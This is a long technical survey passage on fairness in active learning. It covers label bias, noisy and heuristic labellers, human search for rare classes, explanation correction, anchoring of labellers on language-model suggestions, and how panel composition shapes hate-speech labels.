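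$$\text{information about the outcome}\;-\;\beta\times I(\theta;\phi\mid D),$$

where $I(\theta;\phi\mid D)$ is the mutual information between the outcome $\theta$ and the group $\phi$ given the data $D$. It is zero if knowing the group would not change the prediction at all. The developer chooses $\beta$. For active learning, the information about the outcome is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcomes of future people, not about the model's parameters.

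The developer can instead penalise data that help a model guess someone's group, or combine both penalties. Hiding the group alone is not enough. In a simulation where sensors had to locate a hidden source, penalising only information about the sensitive coordinate could strengthen the link between it and the target coordinate.

The active learning tests used random forests and compared FairBED with random sampling, entropy and FairBED's information score without its penalty. The researchers requested 200 labels on an artificial population and 400 each on US census incomes and student graduations, and repeated each run 24 times. In the table, "direct effect" is how much the prediction changes, on average, when only the person's sex changes. The parity gap is the difference between the average predicted chances for men and women. Both are in percentage points.

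| | Income: accuracy | Income: direct effect | Income: parity gap | Graduation: accuracy | Graduation: direct effect | Graduation: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.9% | 5.9 | 24.4 | 81.9% | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| Entropy | 84.1% | 8.6 | 18.1 | 82.7% | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| No penalty | 83.8% | 7.3 | 23.8 | 82.7% | 2.6 | 15.4 |
| Penalty on the link, β = 1 | 80.1% | 4.2 | 23.0 | 79.8% | 1.9 | 16.6 |
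| Penalty on the link, β = 10 | 74.1% | 3.3 | 17.1 | 71.7% | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Penalty on both, β = 10 | 66.6% | 2.5 | 11.6 | 65.0% | 1.4 | 9.9 |

The penalty reduces the direct effect but also lowers accuracy. A model that has learned less will often show a smaller direct effect, so the better comparison is with random samples that give the same accuracy. Compared with those samples, penalising the link reduced the direct effect by up to 26% on incomes and 33% on graduations. On the artificial population, the reduction also appeared in two other types of model that were not used to choose the data.

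Surprisingly, plain entropy has a smaller parity gap than random sampling, along with the highest accuracy on incomes. FairBED achieves a slightly smaller gap only when its penalty on the link is strong enough to lower accuracy by 10 points. But entropy also has the largest direct effect of any rule in the table. Someone who cares about equal average predictions would choose entropy here, while someone who cares about treating identical applicants identically would choose FairBED.

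FairBED defends its choice on the grounds that these are different kinds of fairness. It uses individual fairness, which requires that two people with the same relevant features get the same prediction. Predictions can still differ between groups if their features differ, for instance because women in the data work fewer paid hours. The developer therefore has to decide which features are acceptable grounds for a prediction. If the bank accepts postcode, any disparity that arises through postcode counts as fair, but excluding it deprives the model of any legitimate information it carries about repayment.

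## Simulations in which the labels are biased

All the benchmark tests above treat the recorded labels as correct, so they can't show what happens when labels are wrong more often for one group than another. Li and colleagues tested this in the 2022 paper that defines label bias. They trained models on biased labels, as a developer unaware of the bias would, and scored each model against both the biased labels and better ones.

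### Two data sets with two sets of labels

They compared five query rules: random sampling; uncertainty sampling; FAL; the adaptive sampling of Abernethy and colleagues, which favours the worse-served group; and a variant of it that picks the most uncertain person instead of a random one.

The first data set was the Adult income data, where about a third of the men but only a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. Li and colleagues imagined a developer who uses income as a proxy for something else, such as a person's contribution to the economy. Women's lower wages and unpaid work at home would make income a biased label for that purpose. The researchers adapted an idea from Jiang and Nachum to create a target label. They picked low-earning women at random and changed their labels to "high" until women and men had the same share of "high" labels. With these rounded figures, that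 means changing 23 of the 90 "low" labels for every 100 women. Each run started with five women and five men and added one label at a time, up to 200.

The second data set had 1,471 tweets, some of them in African American English (AAE). Labellers who don't know the dialect may take harmless words for insults, and Li and colleagues cite research which found that tweets in AAE were more likely to be labelled offensive in several widely used collections. About ten of 170 crowd workers had labelled each tweet, and Li and colleagues kept only the label from the one with the largest bias against AAE. They used an earlier majority vote of three or more crowd workers as the target label. Those workers had been told to judge each tweet in context and not by particular words. These runs started with ten tweets and added ten more in each of 60 rounds.

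The rules worked only from the recorded labels. The fairness rules were designed to equalise true positive rates between men and women, and false positive rates between dialects. Li and colleagues averaged the results over ten random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing.

### How the true gap grew while the measured gap shrank

On the recorded incomes, models trained with FAL were more accurate for women than for men, and the gap narrowed somewhat as labels accumulated. On the target labels, the same models were less accurate for women, and the gap widened. A developer who stopped after about 80 labels would have found nearly equal true positive rates on the recorded incomes, but on the target labels the rate for women started lower than the rate for men, and the difference grew. The other four rules gave similar patterns.

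Two extreme models show how this can happen. The table gives their accuracy, using the rounded figures above.

| | Recorded labels: men | Recorded labels: women | Target labels: men | Target labels: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts "low" for everyone | 67% | 90% | 67% | 67% |
| Reproduces every recorded label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

As a model learns the records, it moves from the first row towards the second. The measured gap shrinks from 23 points to zero, while the true gap grows from zero to 23. A better query rule causes this shift with fewer labels.

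The true positive rate can be even more misleading. Suppose a model finds 60% of the recorded high earners of each sex, which satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, and predicts "high" for 5% of the women recorded as low earners. Of every 100 women, 33 have a high target label, but only ten of them are recorded as high earners. The model finds six of those ten and about one of the other 23, so its true positive rate on the target labels is about 22% for women, compared with 60% for men.

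A sampling rule can misidentify the disadvantaged group for the same reason. Measured against the recorded labels, a model that has learned little is more accurate for women than for men, because a smaller share of women have high incomes. Adaptive sampling then treats men as the disadvantaged group and labels more of them. Choosing women instead might not have solved the problem, because their new labels would have contained the same errors.

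Biased labels can also reverse the fairness ranking of query rules. On both data sets, uncertainty sampling looked like the fairest of the five rules on the recorded labels but appeared to be the least fair on the target labels. In the income data, switching to the target labels lowers women's accuracy by roughly 20 points for any model that predicts "low" for nearly all the women whose labels changed, and it does not change men's accuracy. If two such models have measured gaps of 15 and 10 points in favour of women, their true gaps are about 5 and 10 points against women, so the one that looked fairer is less fair.

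In the tweet data, models trained with uncertainty sampling at first looked more accurate on AAE than on other tweets when measured against the biased labels, and that gap closed with more labels. Measured against the target labels, they were less accurate on AAE, and the gap grew. A likely reason is that a worker who calls most AAE tweets offensive makes those labels easy to predict from dialect alone, so a model can score well on them by copying the worker's mistakes.

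A held-out test set doesn't reveal any of this if its labels come from the same source. It can show that a model has memorised its training examples, but a model that learns the labellers' errors will score higher, because the test labels contain the same errors. Fixing this requires more reliable labels for at least part of the test set. With 200 such labels per group and a model that is about 80% accurate, the measured accuracy gap between two groups has a standard error of about 4 points. A test of that size can detect a gap of 20 points but can't reliably detect one of 5.

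### How strong the evidence is

The income result depends heavily on a target label that Li and colleagues made up and say isn't a faithful estimate of anyone's economic contribution or skill. It also depends on the size of the invented bias. If switching labels had lowered women's accuracy by 5 points instead of 20, the rules with measured gaps of 15 and 10 points would have had true gaps of 10 and 5, and the ranking would have been correct. The experiment shows that label bias can reverse a comparison, but not how often it does.

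Because Li and colleagues changed the labels at random, no model could predict which low-earning women had a high target label. At best, a model could predict "high" for women whose chance of a high recorded income was above about a third, instead of a half. It would still miss most of these women, so even training on the target labels would leave a large gap. Some of the harm in this simulation therefore comes from the target label being unpredictable, rather than from training on the wrong label.

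The random changes may also explain why aiming for equal opportunity didn't help here, although Blum and Stangl proved that it can recover the best model from biased labels. Their proof requires the records to miss the same share of qualified people whatever their features. In the income simulation, a woman with a 5% chance of a high recorded income has about a 29% chance of a high target label, so the records miss about five in six such cases. At a recorded chance of 50%, they miss only one in five. (FAL also pursues equal opportunity through its choice of examples, whereas Blum and Stangl impose it during training.)

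The tweet labels are real, so they are better evidence than an invented example that the problem can occur in practice. But they were chosen as a worst case, with one label per tweet from the most biased worker available. Each worker labelled fewer than 90 tweets on average, so some of the apparent bias was probably due to chance. The accuracy gaps were also small, within about 6 points in either direction.

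A developer with ten labels per tweet would normally take a majority vote. According to *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026), a majority vote can amplify bias in a small crowd, but it quickly approaches the fairness of the true labels as the crowd grows, provided the labellers are good enough. Suppose each labeller independently flags 40% of harmless AAE tweets and 20% of other harmless tweets. The gap between the two rates is 20 points with one labeller, 25 with a majority vote of three, and about 7 with a majority vote of 51. If a shared prejudice led each labeller to flag 60% of harmless AAE tweets, a majority vote would flag even more of them as the crowd grew.

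The reference labels also came from crowd workers, and Li and colleagues accept that they may be biased. They argue that such bias would make their results understate the problem, which is right if the reference workers shared some of the bias against AAE. People can also reasonably disagree about what is offensive, so part of the difference between the two sets of labels may be what Gruber and colleagues call human label variation rather than error.

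Research without active learning also supports the concern that biased labels make models less fair. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on several data sets with increasing amounts of label bias, and found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did. On most of the data sets, including Adult, the true positive rate fell for the disadvantaged group and stayed stable for the advantaged one. *GFLC* (2025) cites earlier work in which wrong labels made some fairness-aware methods more biased than ordinary ones.

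*On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) proves that calibration has a similar problem. Group sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group. In the earlier bank example, 70% of one set of group B applicants were qualified, but only 42% appeared qualified in the labels. If group A's labels are accurate, a model that gives both groups a score of 42% is fair on the recorded labels, but that score means a 42% chance of being qualified in group A and a 70% chance in group B. The paper's correction reduced such gaps by up to 7.2% without significantly lowering overall accuracy. It assumes that label errors depend only on the true label and the group, and it uses each group's error rates.

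### Simulated labellers with other systematic errors

Some labellers make most of their mistakes on hard cases, which are also the ones uncertainty sampling picks. Uy simulated this on three data sets, covering breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. A separate model estimated how difficult each case was, and harder cases had a higher chance of a wrong label. The average error rate ranged from zero to 30%, but the 20 starting labels and the test labels were always correct.

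On the tumour data, errors on hard cases reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about 1 point more than random errors did at six of the eight non-zero error rates. This is a substantial loss, since the advantage with clean labels was 1.8 points. The other two data sets showed no such effect, and uncertainty sampling did not fall below random sampling on any of the three when averaged over the whole run. Uy also matched the number of wrong labels in the two conditions and found no clear evidence that errors on hard cases do more damage than the same number of random errors. On the telescope data they sometimes did less. These errors did not depend on group membership, so the results provide little evidence about label bias.

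A labeller may also rely on one piece of information and ignore the rest. A loan officer might approve everyone whose income is above the median, for example. *A drop-out mechanism for active learning based on one-attribute heuristics* (2025) estimates when this shortcut is likely to give a wrong label and hides information that might mislead the labeller. For two attributes whose values differ from their medians by $a$ and $b$, the estimated chance of a wrong label is

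$$P(a,b)=0.5-\frac{1}{90}\tan^{-1}\!\frac{\min(a,b)}{\max(a,b)},$$

with the angle in degrees. The formula assumes that a straight line through both medians separates the two classes, and that the line's slope is unknown within a certain range. The more possible lines there are that put a case on the other side from the shortcut, the higher the estimate.

If an applicant's income is 1 unit from the median income and their credit score is 10 units from the median score, on comparable scales, the estimate is about 44%, because an officer who looked only at income would be relying on a nearly average value. If both were 10 units away, the estimate would be zero. When the estimate exceeds 30%, the method marks the attribute closer to its median for removal. It hides up to two attributes from the labeller for each case, but the model still trains on all the attributes.

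The researchers tested this on ten data sets with two kinds of simulated labeller, one using the single most predictive attribute and the other a short decision tree. They report that "effectiveness" improved by at least 70%, but this refers to active learning's lead over random sampling, which was small to begin with. With entropy sampling, the average area under the accuracy curve rose from 361.11 to 365.54, or about 1.2%. With the other query rule, it rose by 0.9%. Both gains were statistically significant, and the method helped in about 15 of the 20 combinations of data set and labeller.

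The researchers did not include real people, who may respond differently to missing information, because nobody can know which shortcut a person is using. They also warn that the method could make results worse when labellers' shortcuts are already good. The method is further limited in dealing with label bias because it hides attributes whose values are close to average, whether or not they reveal someone's group. An officer prejudiced against a particular postcode could still see it whenever the method didn't hide it.

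### Combining selection with correction

The closest methods from 2024 to 2026 each handle only part of the problem of choosing examples while correcting biased labels. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) presents OLAS, a method that chooses both the example and the person who labels it. OLAS buys one label per example and tries to limit the highest expected error. In most tests, which included a set of real warranty claims, it was the most accurate method or close to it.

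OLAS assumes that each labeller's accuracy is known from past data, and that errors become more likely as the model becomes less certain. Its single accuracy figure for each labeller can hide label bias. If 80% of applicants belong to group A, someone who labels 98% of them correctly but only 58% of group B has an overall accuracy of 90%. OLAS would choose this labeller over one who is right 88% of the time in both groups, even for applicants from group B.

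*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) spends part of the labelling budget on rechecking labels that look wrong. It sends them back to the same labeller, which saves money and can correct careless mistakes. But a labeller who mislabelled a tweet because they misread African American English (AAE) will probably mislabel it again.

*Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) addresses label bias, but it chooses among examples that already have labels. It uses the predictions of a model that wasn't trained on the task instead of a set of trusted labels. Since that model may also be biased, the method adds a correction based on peer prediction, which judges answers by comparing them with other answers when nobody knows the truth.

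*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) presents DeCoLe, a method for finding wrong labels. Earlier detectors assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. DeCoLe lets it depend on the group as well, because labellers of hate speech, for instance, are more likely to miss attacks on LGBTQ people. In tests on hate speech data, DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels than earlier detectors and improved detection for every group.

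A developer could combine DeCoLe with a query rule by sending the suspect labels to a more reliable labeller. This would work only where the features give some clue that a label is wrong. The income simulation had no such clue, because Li and colleagues had picked the women at random. Testing the combination would require data with the original labels, better labels and each person's group, which they say are rarely available together.

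## Experiments in which people choose examples or correct explanations

Besides labelling the examples that a query rule picks, people can search for examples themselves or correct the model's explanations. Researchers have tested both, though some of the best-known results come from simulated people.

### Searching for a rare class

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, describe an extreme shortage of examples. They were working at AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech, pornography and the like. Depending on the category, between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable. Attenberg and Provost suggested asking people to go and find such pages, using a search engine and their own knowledge. (The work appeared the next year as *Why label when you can search?*)

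Starting with one example of a rare class can save many labels, as a toy case shows. Suppose the examples lie along a line, and the rare class occupies a single stretch that covers a thousandth of it. Someone who labels random points needs about 1,000 labels, on average, to hit that stretch. Given one point inside it, repeated halving locates both ends to within a ten-thousandth of the line with fewer than 30 labels.

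The main experiment used six collections of text in which the rare class made up between about one in 20 and one in 200 of the documents. A program that knew the labels simulated the human search by drawing equal numbers of examples at random from the rare class and from everything else. Models trained on these examples improved much faster than models trained with random sampling, uncertainty sampling or a committee-based rule designed for unbalanced data. When the researchers made one class as rare as one in 10,000, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single example of it in 10,000 labels.

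On a set of newsgroup posts where science was the rare class, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stalled. Attenberg and Provost tracked how the model ranked every science post during the run. The model confidently placed some groups of these posts outside science, and their rankings barely changed as labels came in. The model improved again only after uncertainty sampling had used up the less certain posts. The same problem arose with the market traders in the bank example, and searching avoids it because a person decides where to look without using the model's confidence.

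Searching takes more work per example than labelling. On the newsgroup posts, searching and labelling gave about the same improvement for the money when a search cost eight times as much as a label. AdSafe Media could get several hundred objectionable pages from online workers, each for about twice the cost of labelling a page, although the searches took longer to complete. Attenberg and Provost also tried searching until further spending brought little improvement, then switching to uncertainty sampling. This combination beat either method alone, even when a search cost eight times as much as a label.

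### Paying people to find confident errors

In guided search, people look for examples of a class, whether or not the model already recognises them. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) instead asked people to look for the model's mistakes, especially those it made with confidence. Ordinary checking rarely finds these. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and a classifier mislabels 5% of both hateful and harmless pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier labelled harmless.

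This study used real workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the researchers had to revise the game several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether a page had fooled the classifier. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The final version set a separate task for each kind of error and paid up to 50 cents a page, with higher pay for errors the classifier had made with more confidence. Other people checked the submissions.

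For comparison, student interns checked a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels.

| | Errors among pages workers submitted | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

For a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most errors in the random sample were pages it had only narrowly misclassified. The percentages probably overstate how well the game finds errors, since workers saw the classifier's decision before submitting a page and could leave out pages it had classified correctly.

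A new model trained on the confident errors that workers found could learn to separate the objectionable pages from the harmless ones, which suggests that the original classifier was missing whole kinds of page. The new model did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the ones the workers found. Attenberg and colleagues did not test whether adding the workers' pages to the training data improved the classifier. They warn that training a model on too many of its worst errors can make it worse.

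Later projects also challenged people to find a model's mistakes. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers a readable rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions, so they have a specific target. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public contest to find photographs that image classifiers got wrong.

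### What searchers miss

The simulated searcher in the guided search experiments drew fairly from the whole rare class, but real people find what they can imagine and what a search engine ranks highly. Attenberg and Provost accept that this could bias their results either way, since the first pages a person finds might be unusually informative or might all be of one kind. In their experience, fixed keyword filters are considerably more biased than human searchers. Filters also tend to shape the test data, so the test doesn't reveal what they missed. The "birth control" search that favoured Catholic perspectives has this sort of fault, as does a search for hate speech that covers race and religion but not dwarves or data miners, both of whom Attenberg and colleagues found to be real targets.

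Searching also makes it harder to measure how good the model is. In a simulation, *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found that user searches supplied rare examples early without worsening the model's generalisation, but made estimates of its performance biased. The importance weights described earlier can't correct this bias, because nobody knows the probability that a searcher will find a given page. A developer who uses search therefore needs a separate random sample for testing.

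A developer can also show people where the model is failing. In *An Interactive Approach to Bias Mitigation in Machine Learning* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2021), a user compares plots of a loan model's errors for men and women and picks a region where they differ. The program then adds 20 records from that region to a training set that starts with 200. The demonstration involved a single user. Its labels came from the loan records, so the user could change the mix of examples but not correct a wrong label.

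If the missing people aren't in any available data, experts can help to invent them. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) proposes four steps for medical data:

1. The expert looks at which groups have few records and how well the model does on each.
2. The expert sets joint conditions on new records, such as 50 diabetic patients in their fifties with high cholesterol and high blood pressure.
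3. The expert filters out impossible results, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18.
4. The expert edits doubtful records and sees how the model's prediction changes.

The researchers designed screens for these steps with five healthcare experts, in sessions of about half an hour each. The experts liked the idea, but nobody tested whether it makes a model more accurate or fairer. Unlike searching, it also risks adding a mistaken belief about a group to the data as a label, because the expert decides which invented patients have diabetes.

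### Correcting the model's reasons

*Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes explanatory interactive learning, in which the query rule picks an example as usual, but the person also sees the model's prediction and the features that contributed most to it. The person can then correct the label, the reasons or neither. Ordinary active learning would not reveal when a prediction is right for the wrong reasons.

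Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, adapted an earlier algorithm of this kind, called CAIPI, to reduce gender bias. They used the German Credit data, which lists 72% of 690 men and 65% of 310 women as good credit risks. For the explanations, they used SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into a baseline $\phi_0$ and a contribution $\phi_i$ from each feature:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i.$$

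One correction goes like this:

1. The program trains a model on 550 labelled applicants, scores 150 others, and picks the one closest to 0.5, the boundary between good and bad risks. Suppose this is a woman who scores exactly 0.5, which counts as a bad risk.
2. The user compares the prediction with her actual record. If it were wrong, the user would correct the label and the round would end. Suppose it is right.
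3. The program shows the explanation. In an example that Heidrich and colleagues plot, the score starts from a baseline of about 0.27. Low payments into her bank account, less than four years in her job and being female all raise it, while the size of the loan lowers it.
4. The user marks the explanation as biased, because being a woman counted towards the unfavourable prediction. (Being a man and getting a favourable prediction partly for that reason would also count.)
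5. The program adds her record to the training data with the label "bad risk", along with a copy that differs only in listing her as a man. It then trains the model again.

The two records have different sexes but the same label, which weakens the link between sex and credit risk in the data.

All the corrections in the tests came from a simulated user, a program with access to every label. It marked an explanation as biased whenever sex contributed more than 0.005 in the direction described in step 4. Over 100 rounds, it corrected the label about 35 times and the explanation about 30 times. Heidrich and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary model and with Reweighing, which weights the training examples to achieve demographic parity. The gaps between men and women are in percentage points.

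| | Ordinary model | FairCaipi | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in share predicted good risks | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 5.1 | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 26.2 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Accuracy | 73% | 76% | 72% |

FairCaipi reduced all three gaps without losing accuracy, but the test was small. Its 300 applicants would include only about 60 women who were good risks, so changing the prediction for one of them moves women's true positive rate by 1.7 percentage points. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the 100 extra labels without the flipped copies, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

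The method addresses a model's reliance on sex but not wrong labels. If the bank wrongly recorded a woman as a bad risk, a correction adds an invented man with the same wrong label. Heidrich and colleagues also doubt that the method can handle features that stand in for sex, because the explanation may never mention sex. Their simulated user needed no judgement, so the tests don't show whether real people would notice biased explanations. The design includes a warning for users whose corrections make the fairness measures worse, but testing this warning would require a study with real users.

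### What people do when they see an explanation

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on real people. They analysed data from 36 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether people in the Adult income data earned more than $80,000 a year (the original $50,000 threshold, adjusted for inflation). Twelve workers saw only each person's details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the details, the prediction and a bar chart of the features behind it.

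Each worker practised on 20 cases with answers, then labelled 20 cases for an early model that had started with two labels and 20 for a late model that had already learned from 200 more. The cases were chosen by uncertainty sampling, and the model was retrained after every answer.

| | Early: agreed with model | Early: label correct | Late: agreed with model | Late: label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
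| Details only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| With prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| With prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Workers who saw explanations agreed with the model more often, by 8 points early and 12 points late, but their labels were no more accurate overall. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing explanations led workers who had done well during practice to give better labels, while those who had done poorly gave worse labels and accepted wrong predictions more often. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help the less knowledgeable workers most. Each group had only 12 people, so these differences need to be replicated. The three groups' models learned about equally well.

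A larger problem in all three groups was that, by the late stage, uncertainty sampling had left workers with such hard cases that they were right only 54% to 59% of the time. Twenty more labels at that stage changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas 20 labels in the early stage had raised it by 12 to 14 points. Simulations that reveal a correct label for every query omit these labeling errors.

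Explanations did help people judge when to trust the model. Workers who saw them rated their trust at 2.4 out of 5 for the early model and 3.0 for the late one, while the other groups' trust did not rise in this way. Workers who saw explanations also reported more mental effort, about 3 out of 5 compared with about 2 for those who saw only the details, but the increase was clear only among people who knew something about AI.

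The workers also left 258 comments on the explanations, and just under half were too vague to use. In 81 comments, workers wanted to change how much a feature counted. In only 28, they asked to remove, reverse or add a feature, which is closer to what FairCaipi allows. Many of these 28 expressed surprise at the role of sex or race, as in "not sure why females would be rated negatively". So people notice the use of such features without prompting, at least when sex appears openly in the chart. Ghai and colleagues did not feed the comments back into the model, so their experiment can't show whether real corrections to explanations improve it.

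### Do suggestions pull labellers towards the model?

The pull towards a suggestion is called anchoring, and the strongest recent evidence for it comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The researchers recruited 410 online workers. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, using 20 possible labels, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of the five chose. Without suggestions, the workers' labels included 40% of those GPT-4 had picked. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

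GPT-4's influence on the labels changed both the findings and the model's apparent performance. The number of excerpts labeled with "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated rose from 4 to 19. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. A bank could get a similarly inflated result if its staff review its model's suggestions and then use the reviewed labels to test the same model.

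That pull may not all be harmful. Workers agreed with one another only weakly or moderately on this task, so their unaided labels weren't a reliable standard, and some suggestions may have helped them notice things they had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives examples of clues that people overlooked but a language model caught, such as "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker is vegetarian. But the higher F1 score doesn't show whether the labels improved, because the model helped to write the answers.

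Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which kinds of wrong suggestions people fail to catch. They asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as AI output. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. Because everyone saw suggestions, the study can't separate the effect of anchoring from the difficulty of the task. Still, prejudiced labels are probably more similar to the errors that required understanding the rules than to swapped digits.

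Participants rejected fewer suggestions if they had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, presumably to save effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Paying a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong.

Smaller studies found weaker effects. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in texts agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time when they saw its answers, and only slightly less often when they didn't. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) found signs of only a minor influence on people marking up the meaning of sentences. The large effect in Schroeder and colleagues' study may be partly due to its long list of labels, several of which could plausibly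 fit the same excerpt.

In active learning, anchoring can turn a group disparity in the model into label bias. Suppose the bank's model wrongly suggests rejecting 40% of good borrowers in group B and 10% in group A. If labellers accept half of its suggestions without checking and otherwise label correctly, the next model will train on labels that are wrong for 20% of group B's good borrowers and 5% of group A's.

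Two recent projects tried to avoid anchoring by changing the timing or number of suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* revealed the model's answer only after the person had made a first judgement. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) shows people two models' conflicting answers, so they have to choose between them. Both precautions make sense, but neither project measured how much anchoring it prevented. The second would do little about errors that both models share, because the models would then agree.

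### What each job adds and costs

The times and prices below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the relative costs.

| Job | What the person adds | Reported time or price |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling without help | An independent answer | 54 to 72 seconds per conversation excerpt |
| Reviewing suggested labels | A check, but a less independent one | 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt |
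| Searching for a rare class | Examples the query rule may never reach | About twice the price of a label |
| Finding confident errors | Cases the model wrongly considers settled | Up to 50 cents per error, plus checking |
| Correcting explanations | Which features should not count | No timings from real users |

Suggestions don't reliably save time. The reviewers in the table were slower partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), which tested a tool for labelling opinions in text, suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, but the comparison had only eight pairs of measurements. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, hiding the suggestions made labelling take about 50% longer. A developer may well decide that labelling a test set without suggestions is worth the extra time, even if suggestions are good enough for some of the training data.

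Whether searching is worthwhile depends mainly on how rare the examples are. Suppose finding one example by searching costs as much as labelling two cases. If one case in 200 belongs to the missing group, random labelling takes 200 labels on average to find an example, so searching costs far less. If half the pool belongs to that group, random labelling takes only two labels per example, which costs the same as searching and provides a fairer sample of the group.

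## Experiments on who gives the labels, including language models

An ordinary query rule chooses which example to label and accepts any label it receives. For hate speech, the label depends heavily on who gives it, so choosing the labeller can change a model about as much as choosing the example. A few recent methods choose both the example and the labeller.

### Who finds a post offensive

Much of the early evidence concerns African American English (AAE), the dialect in the tweet simulation above. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found the same bias against AAE in crowd workers' labels for two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. A model trained on the smaller collection added its own errors, flagging 46% of the AAE tweets that workers had considered inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned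 English.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether adding a line to the instructions, which takes little effort, would change the labels. New workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Without the added line, workers marked AAE tweets as potentially offensive to someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

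Annotators' beliefs may affect their labels more than their identity does. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were also slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (0.09). Black and white participants did not clearly differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, so balancing this panel by race would probably not have removed a bias against the dialect.

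Identity seems to matter more when a post is about the labeller's own group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Asian people and women. Three members of the group discussed in the post and three other people rated each one. The two trios reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Some of this disagreement is chance. If 30% of all people find a post toxic, two random trios voting by majority will disagree about it 34% of the time.

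The direction of the disagreements is harder to attribute to chance. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ people, but more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient. Existing moderation tools agreed with the members on about 64% of posts, while a tool that labeled every post harmless would have agreed on about 60%.

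### Ten votes and one label

Suppose ten people judge whether a post about a religious group is hateful. Three of them belong to the group.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 3 | 0 |
| Other people | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The majority label is "not hateful", which matches the votes of six of the seven outsiders and none of the members. A model trained on it gets no information about the disagreement. Adding labellers in the same proportions would only make this result more certain. The label depended on whom the developer chose for the panel. If half of the panel had been members and voting within each group had stayed the same, about 57% would have said "hateful" and the label would have flipped.

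Many projects ask only three people. Three people drawn at random from these ten include no member of the group 29% of the time, and a majority of the three says "hateful" a third of the time. Repeating the draw would therefore give the same post different labels.

Settling disagreements between labellers by simple majority is common practice. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech data sets, found 48 that do this. More than half of the data sets in the survey, 78 in all, do not report who the labellers were, so nobody can check whose views the vote removed.

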